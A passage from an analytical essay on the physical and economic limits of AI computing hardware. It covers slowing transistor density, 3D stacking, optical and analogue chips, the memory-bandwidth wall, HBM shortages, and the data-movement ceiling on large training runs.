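Shrinking transistors used to offset these rising costs because each wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers print many chips at once, held twice as many transistors as before. A 20% gain offsets much less. IT之家 reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027. If an A14 wafer cost 20% more than an N2 wafer and held 20% more transistors, the cost per transistor would not change. In the industry figures that Constantin cites, the cost per transistor rose from 2011 and was back to about its 2005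 level by the 3-nanometre generation.

Customers may still pay for a denser chip that costs more per transistor, because it uses less electricity and fits more computing into one package. An AI developer that is short of power has good reason to. But Kurzweil's price-performance curve requires computing to keep getting cheaper, and at a higher cost per transistor, density alone no longer achieves that.

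New generations also take longer to prepare. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the factories and reach high-volume production, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). TSMC works on several generations at once, so it can still release one every few years. But it has to commit money long before it knows how much customers will want to buy, and a mistake takes years to correct.

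### Forecasts that failed

People have predicted the end of shrinking many times. The engineers of the mid-1970s whom Moravec recalls expected it at three micrometres. The industry's own 2015 roadmap predicted that by 2021 it would no longer be economical for manufacturers to shrink transistors, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). A later IRDS paper moved the end to about 2024, and the 2023 edition moved it to 2031. Anyone who trusted these dates would have underestimated the engineers each time. A14 shows no sign of trouble either, and is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage, according to Shilov's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026).

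The forecasts were wrong to predict a complete stop, but right that the old pace would not last. TSMC's memory cell stopped shrinking in 2020, a year before the date in the 2015 roadmap, and Jones finds that density growth has slowed significantly since then.

Transistors also had far more room to shrink in the 1970s. Three micrometres is 250 times the 12-nanometre channel length at which the IRDS engineers expected shrinking to stall, so the problem facing pessimists at that time was their printing equipment rather than the transistor. Tunnelling takes over in silicon at 5 nanometres, which is only a factor of 2.4 below 12. New channel materials, which imec's roadmap includes from about 2041, could extend that range, but they would not by themselves make room for the contacts.

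The evidence for a slowdown now includes chips already on sale and the plans of companies that have every reason to promise their customers more. imec's projections could be too pessimistic, as earlier roadmaps were, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin for shrinking to regain its old importance. At the pace of the 1990s, manufacturers would reach imec's projected 2038 density before the end of 2030.

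## What could take over when shrinking ends

If density grows only 10% a year, as imec projects, Kurzweil's argument holds only if another technology restores faster growth. He proposed building circuits in three dimensions, which is already increasing density in one kind of chip.

### Stacking circuits in layers

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and data centres, stopped shrinking in the mid-2010s because its cells held too few electrons to keep data reliably. Manufacturers went back to larger cells and stacked them in layers, starting with 24 in 2013 and passing 300 by 2024. This made each bit cheaper because the layers share the most expensive manufacturing steps. A machine deposits the layers as plain films, then etches holes through many of them at once. Flash also gives off little heat, since only a few of its cells are active at any moment.

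Logic circuits have neither advantage. Stacking n identical layers multiplies both the operations per second and the heat per square millimetre by n, but the area available for cooling stays the same. An H100 draws about 700 watts over 814 square millimetres, or 0.86 watts per square millimetre. Four such layers would give off 3.4 watts per square millimetre.

A designer can keep the heat constant by running the stacked layers more slowly. TSMC's figures for A14 imply that power rises roughly with the square of speed, because a slower chip can use a lower voltage. If each of n layers gets 1/n of the original power, it runs at 1/√n of the original speed, and the whole stack does n/√n = √n times as much computing. Four layers would double the computing for the same electricity. But they would cost nearly four times as much to make, because each layer needs its own printing steps, so a dollar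 spent on chips would buy only about half as much computing. The energy saving also ends once the voltage can't go any lower.

In a stack of n layers with the cooler on top, heat from the lower layers has to pass through the layers above. If every layer produces the same heat, the boundary below the top layer carries the heat of n − 1 layers, the next boundary down carries that of n − 2, and so on. The temperature difference between bottom and top is then proportional to n(n − 1)/2, which is 1 for two layers, 6 for four and 28 for eight. Manufacturers thin the layers so that heat can move up more easily, but thinning also makes it spread sideways less well. Emma and Kursun (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design*, found that halving the thickness of the silicon made a simulated hot spot about 50°C hotter.

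Stacked memory largely avoids this problem because its layers usually run cooler than the processor. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) notes that stacked logic can place several hot layers directly above one another. *Fine Grain 3D Integration for Microarchitecture Design Through Cube Packing Exploration* (2025) simulated four-layer processors that went above 250°C, far too hot for silicon. Adding metal columns to conduct heat through the layers lowered the temperature to around 100°C. The best stacked designs were 36% faster than flat ones, which is less than one year's growth in price-performance at the recent rate.

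Stacking also compounds the effect of defects. If 90% of single layers work, only 0.9⁴ = 66% of four-layer stacks do, and 43% of eight-layer stacks. Manufacturers can test the layers first and stack only the good ones, but Emma and Kursun warn that test probes can damage a layer only tens of micrometres thick. They recommend testing before thinning, but this misses any defects the thinning causes.

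Manufacturers could build new transistors directly on top of old ones instead of joining finished layers. This would allow many more connections between the layers, but the upper layer must stay below about 500°C during manufacture to protect the transistors underneath, according to *Monolithic 3D Integration for Null Convention Logic (NCL)-Based Asynchronous Circuits* (2026). Carbon nanotubes, which Kurzweil suggested for three-dimensional circuits, would suit this well. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) reports that engineers can make nanotube transistors below 400°C, though they still have to solve problems such as high resistance at the contacts. *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), an article by Lightmatter, a company that has built an optical processor, puts the possible gain in efficiency at only a factor of two, because about half the energy goes into charging the wires between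 transistors.

### Computing with light

An optical processor can use light to do a neural network's matrix multiplications. It represents each input as the brightness of a beam, then passes the beam through a component that dims it by an amount set by the weight. If the input is 0.8 and the weight is 0.5, the component lets half the light through and the beam comes out at 0.4, the product of the two. A detector that receives several beams measures their sum. An array with n inputs and n outputs does n² multiplications in one pass but needs only about 2n converters between digital numbers and analogue signals, so larger arrays should be more efficient.

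Lightmatter's processor had the best measured result of the complete optical systems described here. It ran standard models for images, language and Atari games with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.82 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100, which also does 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second. However, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) described Lightmatter's chip and one from Singapore as matching electronic chips in raw performance.

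In that processor, light only carries the inputs to where they are needed, and electronic circuits then apply the weights and add up the results, according to *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025). Lightmatter now says it is "fully committed" to a different problem, connecting chips to each other.

Processors that multiply and add using light are much further behind. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built one with nine inputs and three outputs that fits in a standard server rack. They project that it would draw 2.5 watts for 27 billion multiplications and as many additions per second, which is 0.022 trillion operations per joule. Most of the power goes to converters and amplifiers. A single pass had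 an average error of 19%, and averaging four passes reduced it to 11%. The processor recognised 98% of handwritten digits and, in a harder test, 72% of small colour photographs.

Changing the weights is also slow. Meyer and colleagues' machine takes 62 milliseconds to load its 27 weights, so loading a billion weights in batches of 27 would take about 27 days. The delay comes mainly from the control electronics, which engineers could speed up considerably. But language models also multiply matrices that they have only just computed, so an optical processor needs to change its weights almost as fast as its inputs. One common optical design can't do this because an ordinary processor needs about 1.5 milliseconds just to calculate the design's settings for a 12 × 12 matrix, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

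Higher precision also takes more power. Zhu and colleagues treat a converter's power as proportional to 2^b × f, where b is the number of bits and f is the sampling rate, so going from 4 to 8 bits takes 16 times as much power. In their simulations, one design that reuses each converted signal many times was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. No one has yet confirmed such results in hardware. *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a combined optical and electronic system that came close to the efficiency of Nvidia's RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. That system too lost much of its energy in conversion.

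*What is next for LLMs?*, a review of optical chips, is far more optimistic. It says the most advanced optical systems are already orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than electronic ones. But it lists an Nvidia GPU at 0.63 trillion operations per joule, while Meyer and colleagues give 5.65 trillion for the recent H200. Zhu and colleagues also warn that published figures for optical chips don't consistently include lasers, converters and control circuits.

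*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that Microsoft engineers designed to avoid most conversions between analogue and digital by keeping the signal analogue. Light does the multiplications, analogue electronics do the rest, and the signal goes round this loop until it settles. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and only the final answer is converted to digital. The team projects that a future version will perform 500 trillion operations per joule, but the one they built has 16 inputs and 256 weights, or 4,096 weights if it runs 16 small networks in turn. The design also suits only models that work by repeated approximation, and today's leading language models don't work that way.

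### Computing inside the memory

Analogue computing is also possible without light. In an in-memory chip, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance G. Applying a voltage V to the cell produces a current I = GV, so the cell multiplies G by V without the weight having to move. The currents from many cells add up on a shared wire.

Analogue circuits could save a great deal of energy. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate that one modern transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules to switch. A digital multiplication and addition takes at least 100,000 attojoules (0.1 picojoules) because transistors must switch thousands of times. An analogue circuit can do the same calculation with a few movements of charge.

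IBM's Hermes chip, from 2023, is the working product-sized chip that comes closest to this. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues list it at 9.76 trillion operations per joule. In 2026, Meyer and colleagues still gave a range of 1.74 to 9.34 trillion for analogue electronic chips, depending on the task.

| System | How it computes | Trillion operations per joule | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
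| Nvidia H200 | Digital, 8-bit, half zeros | 5.65 | Specified peak |
| IBM Hermes | Analogue, in memory | 9.76 | Measured |
| Lightmatter | Light and electronics | 0.82 | Measured |
| Meyer and colleagues | Light | 0.022 | Measured speed, projected power |
| Microsoft | Light and analogue electronics | 500 | Projection |

Hermes looks better than the H200, but the B200 is a fairer comparison because it is built for 4-bit arithmetic, and Hermes's weights are only about as exact as 4-bit numbers. At its rated power of 1,000 watts, the B200 peaks at 10 trillion operations per joule, or 20 trillion when half the weights are zero.

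Converters again use up much of the advantage. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) compares digital and analogue designs, both with 32 × 32 arrays, and finds that the digital one uses less energy per operation. Small arrays put analogue designs at a disadvantage because the energy for each conversion is spread over fewer multiplications. Hermes uses 256 × 256 arrays, so each conversion serves eight times as many multiplications.

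Capacity is a bigger problem for large models. Hermes has 64 arrays of 256 × 256 weights, or about 4.2 million weights in total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so keeping all of them in place would take nearly 670,000 such chips. Using fewer chips would mean reloading weights, the data movement the design is supposed to avoid. The material that stores the weights in Hermes also wears out with repeated writing, so it is poorly suited to training, which changes the weights constantly.

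### Brain-like and reversible chips

Brain-like (neuromorphic) chips keep memory next to many small artificial neurons that send pulses only when there is a signal to pass on. A circuit that receives no pulses does almost no work, so these chips can be very efficient when little is happening, such as when a sensor is pointed at an unchanging scene. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that existing neuromorphic chips mostly use ordinary digital transistors, so they save energy by doing fewer operations and moving less data. Training a large model keeps most of the circuits busy, which removes much of that benefit, and the chips also have low throughput. Mamaluy and colleagues conclude that GPUs and similar processors are still better for such work.

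Reversible computing aims to recover the energy that ordinary chips throw away. A normal circuit loses the energy stored on a wire each time it discharges it. If the voltage changes gradually instead, over a time T much longer than the circuit's natural response time RC (its resistance times its capacitance), the loss is only about

CV² × RC/T

and most of the energy can flow back to the supply. The logic also has to be reversible, keeping enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, which avoids the minimum heat that erasing information must produce.

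The main obstacle is speed. Running ten times slower cuts the energy per operation to a tenth, but each circuit then does only a tenth as much work. Getting ten times the computing from the same electricity would thus take a hundred times as many circuits. The same square-root rule applies to stacked layers, but reversible circuits can keep saving energy after ordinary ones have reached their lowest voltage. Leakage eventually limits these savings too, because current has more time to leak during a slower operation. Engineers have built small test circuits, but a useful reversible processor would need transistors to become much cheaper, and shrinking no longer achieves this.

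### How much four handovers prove

None of these technologies is ready to take over, so Kurzweil's case for a timely successor relies heavily on history, and four past transitions are too few to establish a dependable pattern. Even if each had only an even chance of happening in time, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that all four did. His chart also shows only technologies that succeeded. It leaves out failures such as IBM's attempt to build computers from superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, which the company gave up in 1983 after years of development.

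The successors on the chart also had other uses before computer builders needed them. Telegraph and telephone companies had used relays for decades, and vacuum tubes amplified telephone and radio signals about thirty years before the first electronic computers. Manufacturers put transistors into hearing aids and radios in the early 1950s, before transistors replaced tubes in computers. Integrated circuits are a partial exception because their early buyers included the builders of guidance computers for missiles and spacecraft, but those buyers were willing to pay high prices for small size and reliability. This demand helped manufacturers learn to make the parts cheaply.

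Optical components fit this pattern best among today's candidates. They already carry data between computers, and Meyer and colleagues had their chip made with imec's existing process for optical circuits. Lightmatter's shift to links between chips could give optical manufacturing a paying market, as hearing aids did for the transistor.

Any successor also has to overtake conventional hardware, which is still improving. If that improvement continues at 49% a year, a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much conventional computing in five years. A design that looks ten times better today but takes five years to reach the market would then be less than 1.4 times better.

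### What would count as a successor

The most useful evidence would come from independently testing a complete system on a model people use, at the model's normal accuracy, and counting the electricity used by its lasers, converters, memory and cooling. In one such upcoming test, ARIA, a British public research agency, will install optical servers from the company Lumai in a laboratory that runs real workloads with standard racks, power and cooling, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*.

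Lumai claims at least 16 times better energy efficiency per inference when its servers work alongside digital chips. The optical part handles the stage in which a model reads its prompt, while digital chips generate the answer. By Amdahl's law, even if the optical part used no energy, a 16-fold gain would be possible only if reading the prompt had previously used at least 15/16 (about 94%) of the total. That may be true for long documents with short answers, but it is unlikely for a model that writes long chains of reasoning. Any test of Lumai's claim should therefore cover both kinds of work.

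In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT ran a language model on an optical processor and an AMD GPU, using light to compute Fourier transforms in place of one of the model's attention layers. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* describes the energy savings only as potential and says that commercial systems should follow in the second half of 2027. Repeat orders from customers who had measured their costs would be much better evidence than this demonstration that optical processors could take over when shrinking ends.

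To continue Kurzweil's curve, a new technology would also have to keep improving after it arrived. Optical chips may not have enough room to improve. In one design, tiny rings separate inputs by colour, and Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that typical rings have space for about 100 inputs at a billion samples per second, or 10 at ten billion. They estimate that this design can perform at most 15 trillion operations per joule, which is within the range of the B200's peak figures today.

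## Communication: moving data between memory, chips and sites

Optical and analogue processors lose much of their advantage because data must be moved in and out of them. Ordinary chips have a similar problem, and Dettmers based his case against further scaling on it. Shrinking a chip makes its transistors faster, but not the wires that carry data.

### Why thinner wires are slower

To send a bit, a transistor has to charge or discharge a whole wire through the wire's own resistance, which takes a time of about RC/2. For a wire of length L, width w and height h, the resistance is R = ρL/(wh), where ρ is the resistivity of the metal. The capacitance is C = cL, where c is the capacitance per unit length. So

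delay = ρcL² / (2wh)

Suppose a new process shrinks a wire's width and height to 0.7 of their old values. Its capacitance per unit length hardly changes, because its sides get smaller while the neighbouring wires move closer in the same proportion. But its cross-section wh falls to 0.49 of its old value, which roughly doubles its resistance, so a signal takes about twice as long to travel along a wire of the same length.

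When a wire's width and thickness shrink to 0.7 of their previous size, its delay roughly doubles if its length stays the same. If the length also shrinks to 0.7, the delay does not change, because it is proportional to the square of the length, which falls to 0.49. *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) points out that the longest wires on a chip tend to keep their length from one process to the next. A Dennard step made transistors 1.4 times as fast, so short wires, which shrank with them, fell behind by a factor of 1.4 and long ones by 2.9. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) concludes that wires set a minimum delay that faster transistors cannot reduce.

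The finest wires at TSMC's N2 generation are about 11 nanometres wide. If such a wire is twice as tall as it is wide and one millimetre long, it has a resistance of about 70,000 ohms even in pure copper. With a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, a signal takes 7 nanoseconds to cross it, or 14 clock cycles at 2 gigahertz. Designers therefore send long-distance signals through thicker wires in the upper layers of the chip, which have room for far fewer wires.

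They also divide long wires into pieces with amplifiers, called repeaters, between them. If a wire of length L is divided into n pieces, its own delay is proportional to n × (L/n)² = L²/n, so with enough repeaters the total delay grows only in proportion to L. This weakens Dettmers's rule that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. But repeaters use space and power. *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) reports that they may take up more than half of the logic cells on a chip. By its formula, the delay is proportional to the square root of the product of the wire's resistance and the transistor's switching time. One Dennard step multiplies the delay by √(2.04 × 0.7) = 1.2, so even a wire with the best possible repeaters gets 20% slower.

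Better materials have occasionally helped. Manufacturers replaced aluminium with copper, which has about half the resistivity, and later put better insulators between the wires. Neither change can be repeated, and copper's resistivity rises in very narrow wires.

### The energy of fetching a number

Sending a bit along a wire takes about ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Capacitance grows with the wire's length, so the energy does too. Voltage has nearly stopped falling, so sending a bit one millimetre takes almost as much energy as before.

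Mark Horowitz published the classic energy figures in 2014, for a 45-nanometre process. Lee and Bruck (2026) quote them in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*. A floating-point operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules, reading a cache took 10 to 100, and fetching 64 bits from DRAM, the main memory on separate chips, took 1,300 to 2,600. The table gives energies for a single 16-bit number. Its 45-nanometre figures are for integers and come from *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016). Its newer figures are for floating-point numbers and are calculated from the energies per bit in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023).

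| Step | 45 nm process | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0.18 pJ (addition), 0.62 pJ (multiplication) | 0.15 pJ |
| Fetch from on-chip memory | 8–11 pJ | – |
| Send across the chip | – | 9.6 pJ |
| Send to another chip | – | 16–160 pJ |
| Fetch from DRAM | 640 pJ | 80 pJ |

Fetching a number from DRAM still takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. The drop from 640 to 80 picojoules came more from packaging than from shrinking transistors. Lee and Bruck report that between 45 and 7 nanometres, the energy for a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, but the energy for a 64-bit fetch from conventional DRAM stayed at 1,300. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, reduced the fetch to between 250 and 450. Lee works for SK Hynix, which sells such memory, but the measurements come from Google. Manohararajah and Thangarasa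 (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, cite the same Google study, in which the energy for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 over those generations, while the energy to drive a given length of on-chip wire fell by a factor of less than 2.

Designers can avoid much of this data movement by using each number many times once it has arrived. In Google's TPU chips, data flow through a grid of multipliers that each pass their input to the next. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says that a 256 × 256 grid reuses fetched data more than a hundred times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. Reuse on this scale is possible only if the calculation needs the same number that many times.

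### When arithmetic waits for memory

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. If it is lower than the ratio of a chip's peak speed to its memory bandwidth, the chip's arithmetic circuits have to wait for data.

Nvidia's B200 can perform at most about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so at peak it can do about 310 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The newer B300 reads its memory at the same speed.

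Generating text falls far short of that. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight the model uses and do one multiplication and one addition with it. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte, and 99.7% of its arithmetic capacity is idle. A model with 8 billion weights occupies 16 billion bytes, which take 2 milliseconds to read, while the arithmetic takes 0.0064 milliseconds. Doubling the number of transistors that do arithmetic would cut the arithmetic time to 0.0032 milliseconds, but reading the weights would still take 2 milliseconds.

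Real systems are slower still. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 3.85 milliseconds per token for a model of this size on a B300. A model with a sixteenth as many weights was only about three times as fast, because each token also took about 1.1 milliseconds regardless of model size. They attribute most of this fixed time to software and to starting a long chain of small calculations one after another, and more transistors would not shorten that chain either.

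Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 16-bit weights, each user adds one operation per byte read, so about 310 users would keep a B200 fully busy if it only had to read weights. But the chip must also read a separate key-value cache for each user, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in that user's conversation.

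Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the effect with a model of 1.7 billion weights and conversations of about 16,000 tokens. The weights take up about 2 gigabytes, and each user's cache takes up 1.9 gigabytes. The last column is calculated from the 7.2 billion operations that each token requires.

| Users | Time between tokens | Tokens per second, all users | Energy per token | Operations per byte |
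|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 ms | 445 | 994 mJ | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.95 ms | 1,284 | 459 mJ | 3.0 |
| 16 | 6.35 ms | 2,346 | 347 mJ | 3.6 |

Batching sixteen users produces five times the total output of serving one, but each user waits three times as long. Adding more users cannot raise the intensity above 7.2/1.9 = 3.8 operations per byte, because with many users the caches make up nearly all the data. For conversations of 1,000 tokens the limit is about 31, still a tenth of what the chip needs. Batching helps more with large models whose caches are small relative to their weights.

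The two engineers work for a start-up that wants to replace GPUs for this task, and they used standard software without tuning it. They estimate that tuning would roughly halve the B300's disadvantage against their own design, though tuning would not shrink the caches.

Many large models also divide their weights into "experts" and use only a few of these for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight per token, so if 320 users share a chip, each expert handles only about ten users at a time.

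Extra arithmetic does help when a model reads a prompt or learns from text, because the chip processes many tokens together and reuses each weight across them. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) therefore treat generation as a separate problem, and note that no GPU or TPU had yet been built solely for language-model inference.

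Some techniques use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass, reading its weights once instead of once per token. In training, programs can recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that this saves up to 80% of the memory for 20% more computation.

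### How computing outgrew bandwidth

Gholami and colleagues find that this imbalance grew over twenty years, as the peak speed of server processors rose 60,000-fold while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. On average, speed tripled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 and link bandwidth by 1.4. Part of the gain in speed came from shorter number formats, which also reduce the amount of data to move. But the gap is also large for a fixed format. Ma and Patterson find that 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

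Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening. For 16-bit matrix arithmetic, it has widened much less in recent generations:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 | 312 | 1.55 | 201 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 8 | 313 |

In the Rubin generation, bandwidth grew more than training speed. Nvidia has evidently put more effort into memory as generating text has become a larger part of its customers' work.

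Raising memory bandwidth has been expensive. The P100 of 2016 read its memory at about 0.73 terabytes per second, so the GB300 has 11 times the bandwidth at 5.5 times the price. Bandwidth per dollar only doubled in about nine years, growing about 8% a year, while operations per dollar rose 37-fold. For workloads limited by memory bandwidth, a Kurzweil-style chart of bandwidth per dollar is more relevant than one of operations per dollar, though shorter numbers and batching have increased the work done per byte read.

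### High-bandwidth memory and its shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets its speed from many short connections, including vertical wires through the stacked DRAM chips. According to Ma and Patterson, the bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in the HBM4 standard of 2026. HBM4's gain over the previous generation comes from doubling the number of data pins to 2,048, since each pin runs no faster than before.

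Taller stacks are harder to manufacture. HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper. DRAM is also running into limits on how far it can shrink. A chip's capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but since 2014 quadrupling has taken more than ten.

Memory is also in short supply across industries, which Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, blames on AI developers' demand for HBM. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, expects the shortage to last until 2030 and has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term contracts (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

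A memory maker benefits from such forecasts because they encourage customers to sign contracts early. But SK Hynix's accounts show how scarce memory is. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. Since most of what customers pay is profit, prices could fall a long way once new factories open, and Howell warns of eventual overcapacity. Until then, chip designers can't solve the bandwidth problem just by buying more memory.

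High-bandwidth flash, one of several alternatives to ordinary HBM in development, would stack flash memory in the same way. Each stack would hold about 512 gigabytes instead of 48, with about the same bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so it suits weights better than caches. The extra capacity wouldn't increase speed by itself. Reading a full stack at 1,638 gigabytes per second would take 512/1,638 = 0.31 seconds, so a model that filled it and used every weight for each token would produce about three tokens per second. High-bandwidth flash would instead benefit models that use only a few experts at a time, which could run on fewer chips.

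Another approach puts simple processors inside the memory or directly beneath it. Ma and Patterson say that building them into the bottom layer of an HBM stack would provide the same bandwidth for a half to a third of the power. Lee and Bruck report that UPMEM, which sells memory with built-in processors, claimed a 20-fold gain in efficiency. But in an independent test, some database operations used only 11 to 20% less energy, and others used 58% more.

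Keeping the whole model in on-chip memory avoids the problem, as long as the model fits. Manohararajah and Thangarasa have simulated, but not built, a chip of this kind with a small model designed to match it. They estimate that for twelve users it would be 110 times as fast as a B300. Since on-chip memory is hardly shrinking any more, large models would need many such chips. Groq and Cerebras both began with designs that relied on on-chip memory, but Ma and Patterson note that both later had to add external DRAM as models grew too large to fit on the chip.

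### Splitting a model across chips

The largest models do not fit on one chip, and links between chips are much slower than memory. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second but receives data from chips in other servers at about 50. To keep its processors fully used, the chip would have to do nearly 20,000 16-bit operations for each byte that arrives over the network.

Developers divide training among chips in several ways. Groups of chips can each hold a complete copy of the model and process different text, then combine the corrections they calculate for the weights. Chips can also hold different layers of a model and pass results from one to the next. Or they can split a single layer, each taking a block of its weights, but then they must exchange data after nearly every multiplication. Developers use this last method mainly within a server or rack, where Nvidia's NVLink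 connections are several times faster than the network outside.

Splitting a job into smaller pieces increases the data moved per calculation. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but moves only 3n² numbers, so the number of multiplications per number moved is proportional to n. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, n must be about 900 before memory can supply data as fast as the chip can process it. As a developer adds chips to a fixed job, each chip gets a smaller piece, and eventually they all spend most of their time waiting for data.

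Inference messages are small, so latency, the delay before a message arrives, matters more than how much data a link can carry. Ma and Patterson recommend networks in which messages pass through fewer switches, and switches that combine results on the way.

### A ceiling on training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these costs to estimate the largest possible training run. They assumed a three-month run, H100 chips in servers of eight, no chip failures, and today's training method, which updates the model's weights after each batch of text. They also assumed about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation.

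In their simulation, chips begin to lose much of their efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹, no number of chips can finish in time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this upper limit step by step:

- A model with N weights needs 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, that makes 20N/B updates, which must happen one after another.
- Each update passes forwards and backwards through n layers, with two multiplications per layer each way, so it takes 4n multiplications in sequence.
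- Each multiplication takes at least a time t because of delays within and between chips, however small its piece of work.

The run therefore takes at least 80Nnt/B. If B is 4 million, n is 120 and t is 9 microseconds, a three-month run can train at most about 400 trillion weights. Training takes six operations per weight per token, or 120N² in total, which is 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a model of that size.

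This is another case of Amdahl's law, because adding chips does not shorten the delays. Arithmetic speed does not appear in the formula. Faster arithmetic can even lower the point at which efficiency starts to fall, because the chips finish sooner and wait longer. Efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the older A100 but at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the H100, whose arithmetic speed had increased more than the speed of its links.

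Better links would allow larger training runs, but only up to a point. If every H100 could reach every other at NVLink speed and all delays fell to a tenth of their current length, training would stay efficient up to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches could raise this limit further. The maximum run is proportional to (B/n)², and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that useful batches grow slowly, because beyond some size additional text in a batch adds little. A more optimistic rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek moves the efficiency threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, while another that Epoch AI considers gives 3 × 10³⁰. The limit therefore depends more on how useful batch size grows, which is poorly understood, than on any chip.

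The lower threshold is now close. A three-month training run on all of Colossus 2, which has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, would total about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of its 16-bit peak. That is about a quarter of the threshold, and training compute grows fivefold a year. Newer hardware may have moved the threshold, since Nvidia now joins 72 chips with fast links instead of eight, although the chips are also faster. The upper limit is further off, since even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

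### Optical links and training across sites

Light loses little strength in a glass fibre, so sending data a hundred metres takes hardly more energy than sending it one metre. Most of the energy goes into converting signals between electricity and light at each end. Fibre is therefore the better choice between racks, but copper wires avoid this conversion and use less energy over very short distances. *TPU v4* (2023) describes a Google supercomputer with optical switches that let operators change which groups of chips connect to each other. In 2025, Nvidia announced network switches with optical components built into the chip package, which shortens the electrical part of the path and saves power.

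Optical links can carry far more data, but they do little to reduce delay. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel 100 metres of fibre, so distance accounts for only a small part of the 9 microseconds in the calculation above. The rest comes from switches, software and the chips. Epoch AI finds that latency has improved less since 2017 than any other measure of hardware performance that matters for training.

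Distance matters between sites because a signal needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres. A three-month training run for a model with a trillion weights and the same batch size of 4 million tokens would have 5 million updates, one every 1.6 seconds. If two sites 1,000 kilometres apart split each of the model's 120 layers between them, the 480 exchanges in each update would take at least 2.4 seconds, which is too long. If each site held a complete copy and they exchanged only corrections, the 5-millisecond delay would hardly matter, but each would have to send the other 2 terabytes every 1.6 seconds, or about 10 trillion bits per second. Batches ten times as large would cut this to one trillion.

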